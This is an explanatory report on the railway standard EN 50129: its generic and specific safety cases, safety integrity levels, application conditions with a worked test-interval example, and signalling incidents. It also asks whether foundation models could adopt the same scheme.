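# Generic and specific safety cases in the railway standard EN 50129, and whether foundation models could use the same scheme

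## Railway signalling, safety cases and the standard EN 50129

EN 50129 is the European standard for accepting safety-related electronic systems in railway signalling. CENELEC, the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardization, publishes it, and the current edition, *Railway Application* (2026), dates from May. The standard sets out the evidence a railway needs before it puts a signalling system into service. The central document is a safety case, which demonstrates that a product or system meets its specified safety requirements. A supplier can write one safety case for a reusable product, and each railway that buys the product can build its own safety case on it.

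### What signalling does

A train cannot steer around an obstacle, and at speed it often needs more distance to stop than its driver can see. Signalling keeps trains a safe distance apart and off conflicting routes. An interlocking is the equipment that lets a signal show proceed only when the points (the movable rails at a junction) are in the right position and no other route conflicts. Automatic train protection applies the brakes if a train exceeds the permitted speed. European railways are installing a common form of it, the European Train Control System (ETCS), to replace their many incompatible national systems. ETCS has equipment both on the track and on the train.

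NEN's *Railway applications* (2018), the Dutch issue of the standard's 2018 edition, covers all of this equipment, and on board a train its scope extends to the interface with the brakes. Signalling engineers have an advantage that many other engineers lack, because a stopped train is usually safe. They can therefore design equipment to be fail-safe, which means that it enters or stays in a safe state when something in it fails.

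### Who does what

The supplier develops the system. The railway duty holder is the "body with the overall accountability for operating a railway system", typically a train operator or infrastructure manager, according to a note in CENELEC's November 2024 draft of the current edition. The safety authority authorises the system's operation, but EN 50129 does not define the procedure for this. An independent safety assessor, a person or body outside the project team, judges whether the project has followed the standard and whether the system is fit for its purpose.

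Clause 5.3.4.2 of NEN's 2018 text separates the people in the project team who make the system from those who check it. A designer may not also act as the verifier, who checks that the output of each phase meets that phase's requirements, or as the validator, who judges whether the whole system meets its safety requirements and suits its intended use. One person may be both verifier and validator if another competent person reviews the results. For systems in the two most demanding grades, the validator may not report to the project manager.

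The independent safety assessor may not belong to the project team or report to the project manager, but may work for the supplier, the infrastructure manager or the operator. The assessor is therefore independent of the project but not necessarily of the company. Clause 5.3.15 partly offsets this by requiring that the assessor be accepted by the duty holder or under the law, and by letting the assessor choose the methods of assessment, including interviews, audits, physical inspections and attendance at tests.

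### Hazards and tolerable rates

A hazard is a "condition that could lead to an accident", such as a green signal in front of an occupied stretch of track or a set of points that moves under a train. Under clause 5.3.6 of NEN's text, the project keeps a hazard log from early in the work until the system goes out of use. The log lists every identified hazard with its risk classification and the measures that control it, and staff must update it whenever they alter the system. What counts as a hazard depends on where the analyst draws the system boundary, because the cause of a hazard in a whole signalling system is itself a hazard for the subsystem in which it arises. Analysts therefore repeat the analysis at several levels as the design develops.

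Each hazard has a tolerable hazard rate, which is the highest hourly rate at which it may occur. EN 50129 does not set these rates but leaves them to the duty holder (annex A.1). Under annex A.4.2.4, the duty holder can derive them by explicitly estimating the risk to people, by comparing the new system with existing ones or with acknowledged technical rules, or by using a qualitative method, so long as the method produces a list of hazards with a rate for each.

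The list of hazards typically also marks the boundary of responsibility between the duty holder and the supplier. The duty holder studies the consequences of each hazard, and the supplier looks for its causes inside the equipment. In the 2026 edition, CENELEC calls this the hourglass model, with the list at the narrow waist.

To turn a hazard rate into targets for equipment, the supplier next works out which functions could cause the hazard by failing, and gives each one a tolerable functional failure rate. Where one function alone can cause the hazard, such as the movement of a set of points, its rate equals the hazard rate. When two functions guard against the same hazard independently, as the barriers and lights at a level crossing can, each may have a less demanding target, but only if the supplier shows that no common cause could defeat both.

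### Random and systematic faults

Random faults come from hardware that breaks or wears out at unpredictable moments. Engineers know roughly how often components fail, so they can calculate with them. Annex B.2.2 in NEN's text has a worked example for two identical items that check each other, where a dangerous failure requires both to be faulty at once. If each item fails at a rate *FR*, and the equipment needs a time *SDT* (the safe down time) to detect a fault and force a safe state, then the rate of dangerous failure is approximately

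2 × *FR*² × *SDT*

If each item fails once every 10,000 hours and the safe down time is one hour, the formula gives a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, about 5,000 times lower than for a single item. If a failure is not detected until a maintenance visit 1,000 hours later, the rate rises to about 10⁻⁵ per hour, and most of the benefit of the second item is lost. The formula assumes constant failure rates and no significant common cause of failure.

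Systematic faults are human mistakes that have become part of the system. They can enter through the specification, design, manufacture, installation, operation or maintenance. A programming error is present in every copy of the software from delivery, and it produces the same failure whenever the conditions that trigger it arise. A second identical computer gives no protection, because it runs the same program and its output will match the first computer's. There is also no record of past failures from which to estimate how often an undiscovered mistake will cause one. CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), the software standard EN 50716, states that there is no known way to prove that safety-related software is free of faults once it reaches a moderate degree of complexity.

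EN 50129 therefore handles systematic faults through safety integrity levels (SILs), four grades of rigour from SIL 1 to SIL 4. Each SIL is a set of methods, tools and techniques that should give enough confidence in the result if people use them well. A function's tolerable rate determines its SIL, according to the table in annex A.5.2 of NEN's text. The right-hand column below converts the rates into years for a single function in continuous operation.

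| Safety integrity level | Tolerable functional failure rate, per hour and per function | Equivalent to one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | from 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ | about 11,400 to 114,000 years |
| SIL 3 | from 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | about 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 2 | from 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | about 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 1 | from 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | about 11 to 114 years |

Safety-related functions whose target is less demanding than SIL 1 fall under a lighter set of requirements called Basic Integrity. If a function needs a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour, the supplier has to split it into independent parts or combine SIL 4 methods with further technical or operational measures.

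The table is a convention for matching effort to risk, not a promise that SIL 4 software will fail less than once in a hundred million hours. Under annex A.5.1, a project that has followed the methods for its SIL may leave systematic failures out of the calculation that shows compliance with the target rate. The software standard also shows that the scheme is a convention, since CENELEC requires one set of techniques for SIL 1 and SIL 2 and another for SIL 3 and SIL 4, although the four bands of tolerable rates together span a factor of 10,000.

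Meeting the numerical target is not enough to claim a SIL. The pair of items in the example above reaches 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which lies in the SIL 3 band, but it would count as SIL 3 only if the project had also met that level's conditions for quality management, safety management and technical safety.

### What a safety case contains

Clause 7.1 of NEN's text divides the safety case into six parts:

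1. *Definition of system* identifies exactly what the case covers, including version numbers and the modification status of the requirements, design and application documents.
2. *Quality Management Report* holds the evidence that the organisation controlled the quality of its work, so as to reduce human error at each stage.
3. *Safety Management Report* holds the evidence that the project followed the safety process, including its safety plan, hazard log, verification and validation.
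4. *Technical Safety Report* holds the technical evidence that the design is safe.
5. *Related Safety Cases* refers to the safety cases of any other systems or equipment on which this one depends, and shows that the project has met their application conditions (the rules a user must observe for the safety argument to hold) or has passed them on.
6. *Conclusion* sums up the evidence and argues that the system is adequately safe, subject to its own application conditions.

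Most of the engineering is in part 4, the technical safety report, which has six sections under clause 7.2. Section 1 describes the design, the safety principles behind it and the standards the designers used. Section 2 covers correct operation when nothing has broken. It describes the architecture and the interfaces with people and other equipment, and shows how the hardware and software fulfil their requirements.

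Section 3 deals with the effects of faults. For SIL 3 and SIL 4, the supplier must show that no single random hardware fault can be dangerous, and annex B.3.1 gives three techniques for this. In the first, at least two independent items perform the function and must agree before anything permissive happens. In the second, one item performs the function and an independent check catches any dangerous fault quickly. In the third, the item has no credible way of failing dangerously. The supplier also uses Section 3 to describe the defences against systematic faults that may have survived development, and to show that faults in parts of the system developed less rigorously cannot reduce the safety of the whole.

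Section 4 covers external influences: climate, vibration, altitude, electrical conditions and unauthorised access, including attacks on the computer systems. The safety case is valid only within the range of influences given in the system requirements specification. Outside that range, safety is not assured unless the project has taken special measures. Section 5 states the application conditions. Section 6 reports the safety qualification tests, which the project runs under operational conditions, with extra precautions, before relying fully on the system for safety.

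Before handover, the duty holder receives the safety case, the system requirements, the risk assessment results, the safety requirements and the independent safety assessor's report (clause 8.1). Safety cases for a generic product, a class of applications or one installation all use the same six-part structure, though a project may adapt it for a single installation.

### Editions and companion standards

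EN 50129 began as a prestandard, ENV 50129, in May 1998. The German standards institute's catalogue now lists the prestandard as withdrawn (DIN, *Railway applications*, 1998). A full European standard, CENELEC's *Railway applications* (2003), replaced it in February 2003. The next edition followed in November 2018, and the foreword in NEN's issue describes changes that matter for reusing safety arguments. The committee gathered the safety case requirements into their own clause, clause 7, and added material on pre-existing systems, safety-related tools, computer security threats and safety cases for specific applications.

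The foreword of CENELEC's May 2026 edition lists fewer changes. The committee updated the provisions on safety qualification tests in clause 5, on tools and cybersecurity in clause 6, and on cybersecurity in clause 7. It moved much of the description of the technical safety report into a table, made the insulation requirements in annex C easier to read, and added a column for Basic Integrity to the tables of techniques in annex E. The foreword lists no change to how generic and specific safety cases connect, and the clauses on that subject, 7.3 to 7.5, keep their headings. National standards bodies have until 31 May 2027 to adopt the new edition and until 31 May 2029 to withdraw conflicting national standards. The British issue of the 2018 edition remains available until the 2029 date.

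EN 50129 relies on two other standards, EN 50126 for the life cycle and risk assessment method, and EN 50716 for software. EN 50126 has two parts and covers how to manage reliability, availability, maintainability and safety across a system's life. CENELEC published EN 50716 in November 2023 to replace both EN 50128, the earlier standard for signalling software, and EN 50657, the standard for software on board trains. It set 30 October 2026 as the deadline for withdrawing conflicting national standards. The 2018 edition of EN 50129 refers to EN 50128 for software, whereas the 2026 edition refers to EN 50716.

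### Foundation models

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. The provider is the organisation that trains and supplies the model, and an integrator builds it into its own product or service. An integrator may change the model by fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen dataset), quantization (storing the model's numbers at lower precision so that it needs less memory and computing power) or distillation (training a new, usually smaller model on the original's outputs). Could a provider write a generic safety case for such a model, as a signalling supplier does for a product, and could integrators build their own safety cases on it even after changing the model?

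## The three levels of safety case: product, class of application, single installation

A station's interlocking typically combines computers that the supplier also sells for other uses, signalling rules common to many stations, and data about that station's track layout. Clause 7.3 of NEN's text provides a type of safety case for each level. A generic product safety case covers an item that could be used in several classes of application. A generic application safety case covers a system suited to one class. A specific application safety case covers a single installation, including its physical equipment.

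The three cases reach different points in the system life cycle, which EN 50126 divides into numbered phases. Phases 4 to 10 are system requirements (4), architecture (5), design and implementation (6), manufacture (7), integration (8), validation of the whole system (9) and acceptance (10). In *The Formal Representation of the Safety Case Processes*, Müller, Drewes and colleagues converted the railway standards into flow charts for a European project that aimed to cut redundant safety case work. They observed that EN 50129, then in its 2003 edition, described the structure of a safety case rather than a process.

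### Generic products and generic applications

The supplier of a generic product analyses it in an operating context that does not depend on any application. Since no railway has chosen the product yet, the supplier must assume what will surround it, what it will connect to and which hazards will matter. Under annex A.4.2.2, these assumptions become application conditions unless the user's processes already cover them. More generic systems usually need more conditions, because the supplier knows less about how people will use them.

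Under clause 8.1, the supplier designs and builds the product to meet its safety requirements, and writes plans or application conditions for every later stage, from installation to decommissioning. The supplier also defines and verifies the manufacturing process and runs it on the first production series. Type tests then cover environmental stress, failure modes and correct operation. The plans can be general at this stage, and later projects adapt them to the local language or maintenance organisation.

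For a generic application, the analysis assumes a particular kind of use, such as stations that follow the same signalling principles. The supplier does all the work just described and adds an application design process, including the procedures and tools engineers will use to turn the general system into individual installations. Electronic interlockings are the typical example. The generic application safety case contains the evidence for the common hardware, software and signalling principles, and for the procedures for data preparation, manufacture, installation and commissioning. Each station's project then follows those procedures and records the results in its own safety case.

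A generic application safety case therefore has to justify a procedure that other people will carry out later, on layouts its writers have never seen. Clause 7.4 suggests writing one where several similar installations share a configuration process. The case describes the system before configuration and justifies the rules for configuring it.

### Why generic work stops at manufacture

From phase 8 onwards, the work needs a particular railway to provide neighbouring equipment to integrate with, a site for validating the complete system and a duty holder to accept it. The safety process for a generic product therefore typically ends with phase 7, and the process for a generic application typically stops during phase 7, when the supplier makes the first equipment. Validation usually belongs to phase 9, but for these generic systems it also takes place at the end of phase 7 and covers the manufacture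 of the first item.

Under clause 8.1, duty holders formally accept the generic parts at the same time as the first specific application that uses them. That first installation also provides results from safety qualification tests on a working railway, which the supplier could not have had before. The duty holder and the supplier agree how long and extensive these tests should be, based on how new and complex the system is. Afterwards, a statement records the operating conditions and whether the system has provisional or final approval.

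Where the tests are necessary, their results go into updated editions of the generic and specific safety cases. A second railway can then consult a generic case that includes the first railway's experience. Clause 5.3.12 also lets one specific application safety case refer to another to avoid repeating tests. This permission is limited, because a railway cannot take over another's acceptance of a specific application the way it can for a generic one.

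### The two halves of a specific case

A specific application safety case that builds on a generic one has to cover the application design and the physical implementation. If the duty holder or authority needs to approve these separately, the project can write two safety cases; otherwise it can combine them into one. A project with no generic case must also supply everything that a generic case would have contained.

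For the application design, the project first has to show that its input data describe the real railway correctly. Checking the data against a plan gives little protection against errors if nobody has checked the plan against the track. The United Kingdom's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB, 2013) found such a failure in its investigation at Lindridge Farm level crossing. A project in the Leicester area had redrawn a signalling plan and given the wrong name to a track circuit, a section of track that detects trains. Staff copied the error into a scheme plan and used that plan to check the display on a signaller's workstation. During the check, they moved the level crossing to the wrong section of the display to match the plan. Testing missed the mistake, and the workstation went into service with it.

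The project also needs evidence that its design and deployment processes put the correct data into this installation, and that its data, design and processes comply with the application conditions of the generic system. An installation with faultless data can still fail this requirement, for instance if its engineers used a version of the data format that the supplier had not declared compatible with the software.

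The evidence for the physical implementation includes records of manufacturing and installation, which must comply with the generic system's conditions. It also includes all the results of data preparation, with the analyses and tests that verified them. Site tests and commissioning results must show that the installed system matches the design.

Undetected wiring errors in signalling have repeatedly caused accidents on British railways. *Wrong side signalling failure and derailment at Dalwhinnie, Badenoch and Strathspey* (2022), a report by the Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), describes one in Scotland that left the signalling unable to detect that points were in an unsafe position. RAIB's chief inspector compared the derailment with a collision at Waterloo in 2017 and the fatal accident at Clapham Junction in 1988, which also involved such errors. In another signalling failure,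 Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's railway infrastructure, found that staff had installed equipment without labels or clear drawings, and that testers had made assumptions about what others were testing. Even if a generic safety case prescribes site tests, it cannot contain their results.

Ireland's railway regulator, the Commission for Railway Regulation (CRR), applies the three levels in its approvals. In its *Checklist for evaluation of a Project Safety Case*, issued in February 2021, the CRR asks applicants to state which level they are presenting. They may submit a specific case, with or without supporting generic cases, or a generic application case for future projects. Only a specific case can support an authorisation to put a system into service or on the market. Applicants may refer to generic cases to avoid repeating work and assessments, but they must identify exactly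 what the project is changing, including positions on the network and version numbers.

### Turning a track layout into site data

Configuration turns the generic application into one station's interlocking. Engineers use the track layout and the signalling principles to produce data from which the common software can determine which trains may move. Under clause 7.4, either the generic or the specific case must justify the safety of this process. If the generic case does so, each station's project only needs to show that it followed the process; otherwise, every project has to justify the process again.

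Some of the work depends on tools, and a faulty tool can put a dangerous error directly into the site data. Clause 6.3 therefore requires a hazard analysis of any tool that can affect safety directly, and offers five ways to justify relying on it:

- check its output thoroughly enough to find the errors it might make;
- show a documented history of successful use;
- analyse and test the tool itself;
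- compare its results with those of a different tool;
- use a tool developed to a suitable safety integrity level.

A second tool can reconstruct the input from the first tool's output so that engineers can compare it with the original. Alternatively, an independent rule checker can confirm, for example, the positions of balises, the beacons between the rails that send data to passing trains.

The companion software standards similarly separate common software from site data. In the older standard, CENELEC's *EN 50128:2011* (2011), clause 7 applied only to generic software, while the general clauses also applied to application data and algorithms. EN 50716, which SIST (2024) issues in Slovenia, also provides for software that serves as a basis for various applications and that engineers configure with data.

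How much of the safety argument a supplier can reuse depends on what the designers have left to the data. *Industrial-Strength Verification of Solid State Interlocking Programs* (Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) describes the Solid State Interlocking (SSI), the main type of computer-based interlocking on British main lines. An SSI repeatedly reads the state of the trackside equipment, computes its response and sends out commands. The reading and sending stages are generic, and engineers argue their safety once for each hardware implementation. The computing stage is unique to each area. Engineers write it in a special language and call it data, although it resembles an ordinary computer program. The safety argument for when a signal may clear therefore belongs largely to the specific case.

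*Towards the verification of a generic interlocking logic* (2024) describes a design that puts more of the logic in the common part. Engineers write the interlocking logic once, and a tool generates program code from it for all stations. However, the researchers could verify that code only after adding a particular station's configuration, and large stations had so many interacting components that verification became difficult. They therefore tried to verify the generic logic without assuming any particular station. A successful proof would let the supplier move evidence from many specific cases into one generic case.

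Engineers can already reuse the rules for checking site data. *Why does it fail?* (2026) gives a small example, the rule that a signal may show proceed only when it is safe to do so. Engineers first write the rule without reference to any layout. They then add a description of the tracks, which applies the rule to one railway, and a model of the actual interlocking, which completes the problem for a computer to check.

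Iliasov and colleagues built a tool, SafeCap, that applies this approach to SSI data. One of its rules is that the interlocking must confirm that the track over a set of points is clear before commanding the points to move. A typical interlocking has about 10,000 possible changes of state, and SafeCap checks each against about 50 such rules, which gives about 500,000 statements to prove. The prover fails on fewer than one in 10,000 of the provable statements, so a typical interlocking produces fewer than about 50 false alarms from this cause. By 2021 the team had checked 26 British interlockings. In the six trials, SafeCap took minutes to find known errors, some of them planted, that manual checks or tests would have taken weeks to find. Railways were using it alongside manual checking, and the team was preparing a safety case for using it to replace some of that checking.

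Reusing formal rules saves more work on larger railways. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (2026) notes that the set of ETCS rules is finite and standardised, while every new kilometre of line adds data to check. Engineers therefore express the rules formally once and reuse them on each project. The researchers also propose using a language model to draft rules and other engineering material, but they would keep a draft only if it passed both a formal check and human review.

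Some engineers still prepare the data by hand. *Verification of railway interlocking systems* (2015) describes Belgian practice, in which the expert who wrote the data also tested it, and the engineer in charge of the project reviewed it. Testing every combination of train movements by hand was impossible. Under clause 5.3.4.2 of the 2018 standard, the writer's own tests would not count as independent verification, so verification would rely heavily on the engineer's review.

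### Two examples from the standard

Clause 7.5 illustrates the choices with two projects. The first is a line equipped with the European Rail Traffic Management System, which includes ETCS. One specific application safety case covers the whole line, including an interlocking and an automatic train control system. The project develops both systems within the line's own safety process and relies on no earlier acceptance, so it has to produce all the evidence itself, and the independent safety assessor has to examine all of it.

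The second project is an interlocking for one station. It builds on a generic interlocking for a class of similar stations, which reuses a generic signal actuator, the device that operates a signal. The station's safety case therefore relies on two generic safety cases. The table applies the rules of clauses 7.4 and 7.5 to this example, on the assumption that both generic systems have already had an independent assessment.

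| Evidence | Source | Work for the station's assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Design, fault analysis and type tests of the signal actuator | Referenced from the generic product safety case | Can rely on the existing assessment |
| Common interlocking hardware and software, signalling principles and configuration process | Referenced from the generic application safety case | Can rely on the existing assessment |
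| Compliance with the conditions in both generic cases | New for this station | Assess |
| Layout data, with the analyses and tests of those data | New for this station | Assess |
| Installation records, site tests and commissioning results | New for this station | Assess |

Under clause 5.3.15, the station's assessor, who may or may not have assessed the generic parts, must decide whether the complete system is fit for its purpose. Citing the earlier reports saves the assessor from repeating that work, but does not settle this question. The station's case must also give the versions of the generic products and applications it uses, since an assessment of one version does not automatically cover another. Detailed evidence can stay in separate documents as long as the assessor can obtain them.

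The line's project team also avoids some work because it knows the system's surroundings. It need not write conditions for unknown users or justify a configuration process for other sites. A single case may be cheaper for a unique system. The station's approach is worthwhile when the supplier expects enough similar stations to recover the cost of the generic cases.

### Where the division breaks down

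A sound generic product can run on wrong site data. On 29 December 2008, the day after new signalling came into use at Milton Keynes, a driver waiting at a red signal saw it turn green while another train was still visible on the line ahead. Nobody was hurt. According to RAIB (2010), the SSI data for that signal omitted the information that the track sections ahead were occupied.

The station area had several interlockings, and the error arose at a boundary between two of them. The designer of one changed the information that passed across the boundary, and the designer of the other did not fully understand the consequences. A checker and a tester both missed the omission. The railway industry's own investigation had made no recommendation about the lack of a clear specification for the interfaces between interlockings. RAIB learned of other SSI data errors at Rugby, Glasgow Central, Peterborough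 and Shenfield between 2005 and 2009 that had also gone undetected before commissioning. Even a correct generic safety case for the SSI might not have prevented the incident. Separate specific cases for the two interlockings could also have left the error undetected, unless somebody was responsible for the boundary.

A failure at Stockley in west London showed that the configuration process can be at fault. Network Rail's *Stockley Junction* (2014) traces the site data to an SSI installation of the mid-1990s. At Christmas 2011 engineers moved the area to a newer product, Alstom's Smartlock, with almost unchanged data, and a year later they altered the data for a new layout. In May 2013 a set of points moved even though a route already set over them should have locked them.

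A designer had introduced the error while reworking the data after the first independent check, and later checks failed to find it. The standard test specification did not require testers to set every conflicting route, and the testers did not notice this gap. The specification was based on practice with older relay interlockings, which Network Rail judged a fundamentally unsound basis for testing most computer-based ones. Network Rail searched the rest of the area's cross-boundary data and found no similar errors. Even so, a gap in a shared test specification weakens the evidence for every site that relies on it, whereas an error in one station's data affects only the area that uses those data.

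A third difficulty arises when the first customer shapes a supposedly generic system. This can easily happen under clause 8.1, because the first acceptance and the first operational evidence both come from one railway. Iliasov and colleagues note that signalling principles vary between regions and change over time. The SSI began as a British development in the 1980s and later went to countries including India, Australia and France. It was easier to adapt because its designers had kept the site-specific rules out of the core software. If they had built one railway's rules into the core, another railway that expected only to configure the product would have needed a modified version and a new review of the safety evidence.

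The analysis can also contain hidden assumptions about the first railway, such as how long a train takes to stop or how quickly maintenance staff respond to an alarm. The second railway can check these assumptions only if the supplier has recognised them and written them down as application conditions.

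## Application conditions and how they are passed on

When a supplier records an assumption as an application condition, someone else, such as an integrator, installer, operator or maintainer, has to make it true and keep it true. Clause 5.3.13 of NEN's 2018 text gives the rules for writing and then handling these conditions. A product can be safely integrated into a larger system only if the project handles its conditions correctly, and the larger system's safety case must include evidence of compliance with them.

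Engineers were already managing application conditions before the 2018 edition. An earlier CENELEC guide, which SIST (2010) issued in Slovenia, had diagrams on classifying conditions and managing exported constraints, and the 2018 edition replaced it. The second edition of IEC 62425, the International Electrotechnical Commission's signalling standard, uses the same clause number and title as the 2018 edition.

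### Where conditions come from

Many conditions start as assumptions the supplier makes about the context, interfaces and hazards before it knows which railway will use the product. Others arise later. The supplier must check the assumptions behind the hazard analysis, and some of these become conditions (annex A.4.3.1). If the validator finds that the product deviates from its expected behaviour, the validation report must record any resulting conditions (clause 5.3.11). For example, if a signal controller failed its tests in extreme cold, the supplier might require railways to install it in heated cabinets. The supplier must also write a condition whenever the product cannot fully meet a safety requirement by itself. Finally, the independent safety assessor may add conditions on operation.

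Abbott Risk Consulting's *iESM Volume 2* (2022), a guide to railway safety management, distinguishes assumptions from application conditions. An assumption concerns the rest of the world. For example, the designers of an electric train might assume that the supply voltage will stay within certain limits. An application condition restricts how other people apply, operate, maintain or dispose of the product, for instance by requiring regular inspections. The distinction matters less in EN 50129, where an assumption becomes a condition if the user's processes do not cover it.

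The guide recommends managing assumptions through standards wherever practical. For example, train builders and track engineers both work to a standard distance between the rails, so neither has to send the other a condition about it. Similarly, clause 5.3.13 does not require a condition where complying with general law or standards already prevents the hazard.

Replacing old equipment is harder, because neighbouring systems may depend on properties of it that nobody wrote down. Abbott Risk Consulting advises projects to look for these dependencies with the help of people who know the wider railway, and not to rely on a central register alone.

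The supplier lists the application conditions in Section 5 of the technical safety report. They cover configuration, manufacture, installation, testing, operation, maintenance, electromagnetic interference and the compatibility of software versions with site data. The supplier also describes start-up, normal running, the switch to standby equipment and shutdown, and considers how a railway could replace the product in stages at the end of its life while trains keep running. Even a product with only Basic Integrity functions needs a statement of its conditions.

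Mathematical proofs also depend on conditions, and Iliasov and colleagues list some of the conditions for their tool SafeCap's proofs about interlocking data. Installers must put the trackside equipment where the signalling plans show it and wire the interlocking's inputs and outputs to match the functions in the data. If a plan shows two sets of points always moving together, the wiring must make them do so. SafeCap examines only the data, so it would not detect a wiring error like the one at Dalwhinnie.

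### What a condition does in the argument

A product's safety case supports the claim that if assumptions A hold, the product guarantees G. Computer scientists call this assume-guarantee reasoning. Engineers who want to rely on G in a larger system must either prove that A holds or add A to the assumptions of their own safety case and pass it to whoever uses their system.

Often the engineers can prove only part of A. Suppose that A consists of A₁ and A₂, and that the design of the larger system ensures A₁. The engineers' own safety case then supports the claim that if A₂ and any new assumptions B hold, the larger system guarantees H. In the terms of clause 5.3.13, they have closed A₁ with evidence and re-exported A₂. The clause lets a project re-export all or part of a condition, but the project must address every condition.

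If A is false, the safety case no longer gives a reason to believe G. The product may still be safe, since G may hold anyway if the supplier left a margin. Clause 5.3.13 also requires a link between each condition and at least one hazard that becomes possible or significantly more likely if the condition is broken. If nobody can identify such a hazard, either the rule is not an application condition or the hazard analysis is incomplete.

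The guarantee itself may not be enough for a particular railway. Annex A.5.1 allows a supplier to get approval for a generic product before any risk analysis is available. G may then contain a failure rate that the supplier chose as a commercial target. Each specific application must still show that this rate is low enough to meet its own tolerable hazard rates.

### A worked example: how often to test

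For example, a signal actuator might have two independent channels that must both agree before the signal shows proceed. Each channel develops a dangerous fault at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about once in 11 years. The supplier wants to guarantee that the actuator as a whole fails dangerously at a rate of no more than 10⁻⁹ per hour.

Either channel can fail first, so first faults occur at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. A first fault does no harm by itself, because the signal cannot clear without the healthy channel. The danger comes if the second channel also fails before the equipment has dealt with the first fault. If that takes *T* hours, the chance of a second fault in the meantime is about 10⁻⁵ × *T*. Multiplying the two gives the combined rate per hour:

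2 × (10⁻⁵)² × *T* = 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ × *T*

This agrees with the formula for identical items in annex B.2.2. To meet the target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, *T* can be at most 5 hours.

A daily test would not be enough. At *T* = 24 the rate is 4.8 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, or one failure in about 24,000 years instead of 114,000. This is still within the SIL 4 band, so an engineer who checked only the band could miss that the actuator no longer meets its guarantee.

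*T* is the safe down time, so it includes negation (here, turning the signal red) as well as detection. The condition "Test at least every 5 hours" is enough only if negation takes almost no time. If staff have up to 30 minutes to take a faulty signal out of use, the tests must be no more than 4.5 hours apart. Repair time can generally be left out, since the signal stays red until it is repaired.

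Annex B.2.1 takes the detection time to be the whole interval between tests. This is conservative, because a fault is equally likely to appear at any point in the interval, so the average time from a fault to the next test is only half the interval.

If nobody ever tests the channels, the detection time is the lifetime of the system. For a lifetime of 20 years, the formula gives 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is worse than a single channel. That is impossible for an actuator that fails dangerously only when both channels have failed. The formula is an approximation that works only if the failure rate multiplied by the safe down time is much less than 1. This product is 0.00005 for 5 hours and about 1.75 for 20 years.

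Other assumptions behind the formula may also need conditions. The channel failure rate is valid only for a certain range of temperature, humidity and vibration. If a hot cabinet doubled this rate, the combined rate would quadruple, and *T* could be no more than 1.25 hours. The formula also ignores faults that disable both channels together. If one channel fault in a thousand disabled both, these faults would occur at 10⁻⁸ per hour, ten times the target, and more frequent tests would not reduce that rate. The supplier might therefore require a separate power supply for each channel.

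### Writing the condition down

Under clause 5.3.13, every condition must have a unique identifier and a receiver or class of receivers, such as application engineers, operators or maintainers. It must be unambiguous, complete and suitable for auditing. Receivers must be able to understand it without opening another document, and it must not refer to anything they cannot obtain. All language versions must agree.

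The clause also recommends giving each condition a short title and examples of how to comply, writing it in a language the receiver knows, and keeping all the conditions in one separate document. The list should be as short as possible.

The clause includes an optional template with seven fields. The table fills it in for the actuator with invented details. The actuator can test its own channels, but it depends on the interlocking to start each test.

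| Field | Entry for the signal actuator |
|---|---|
| Identifier | ACT-012 |
| Title | Interval between channel tests |
| Origin | Fault analysis of the signal actuator, version 3.1 |
| Hazard | H-04: signal shows proceed although the interlocking has commanded red |
| Receiver | Interlocking design, site data preparation and maintenance |
| Text | While the signal is in use, start the channel test at least every 4 hours 30 minutes. If a test fails or does not finish, turn the signal red within 30 minutes. |
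| Verification | Inspect the timer setting. Run the system for 24 hours and check the times of the tests in the log. Simulate a failed test and measure the time until the signal turns red. |

An auditor could check compliance with this text. "Test the channels regularly" would be unsuitable because two maintainers could interpret it differently and neither could prove that they had complied. Maintainers do not need the calculation behind the test interval, but the origin field lets an engineer find it if a railway later asks for a longer interval.

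### From the supplier to the maintainer

In the standard's example of a station, the specific application safety case relies on a generic interlocking, which relies on a generic signal actuator. Condition ACT-012 would reach the maintainer through both.

The interlocking supplier receives the condition along with the actuator. The interlocking's software has a timer that starts the tests, and it turns the signal red within a second if a test fails or does not finish. The supplier closes this part of the condition with software test results. But the timer interval is set in each station's site data, because a test briefly holds the signal at red and the interval must be chosen carefully at busy stations. Technicians can also switch off the automatic tests while they work on the equipment. The generic application safety case therefore passes on two narrower conditions, one on the timer setting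 and one on what maintainers must do when automatic testing is off.

At the station, the application engineers set the timer to 4 hours. A verifier checks the setting, and a 24-hour site test confirms that the tests start on time. These two checks close the condition on the timer. The engineers cannot close the condition on the maintainers, because it concerns what people will do years later, so they put it in the maintenance manual and in Section 5.2 of the technical safety report. It might read: "With automatic tests off, start a test by hand at least every 4 hours 30 minutes, or keep the signal at red." Clause 8.2 requires compliance with these instructions after handover.

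Sending a condition does not by itself transfer responsibility for it. Abbott Risk Consulting advises the sender to keep a condition open until the receiver confirms that they understand it and accept responsibility for it. If the sender cannot assign the condition to the right person, they should pass it to somebody who can. The receiver may also need authority to spend money, since a condition such as testing signals by hand at night could require extra staff.

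A receiver who cannot comply has to assess how this affects the risk, and reduce the risk in another way if it is unacceptable. Suppose a station could test its actuators only once a day. With half an hour allowed for negation, the formula gives 4.9 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. If the station's own analysis allowed each actuator 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, its engineers could argue that daily tests were enough. They would have to make that argument in their own safety case, because the supplier's guarantee would no longer apply.

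The clause recommends tracing and checking conditions through the same processes as safety requirements. Abbott Risk Consulting suggests a register, kept in or alongside the hazard log, that shows each condition's source, receiver, hazard and progress.

### How lists of conditions go wrong

A long list of application conditions takes a lot of work to close. If a product has 100 conditions and 50 stations use it, the station projects could have 5,000 entries to deal with between them, although a generic application safety case can reduce this by closing some conditions once for all the stations. The more generic a product is, the more conditions it usually has, so this difficulty would be greater for a foundation model than for a signal actuator. The work also grows when a railway combines products from several suppliers. In *Safety-related Application Conditions*, which describes practice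 at the signalling supplier Thales, Bitsch and Gough (2012) observed that this modular approach was becoming more common. They argued that clear boundaries of responsibility for safety were therefore becoming more important, and presented application conditions as a way to draw them.

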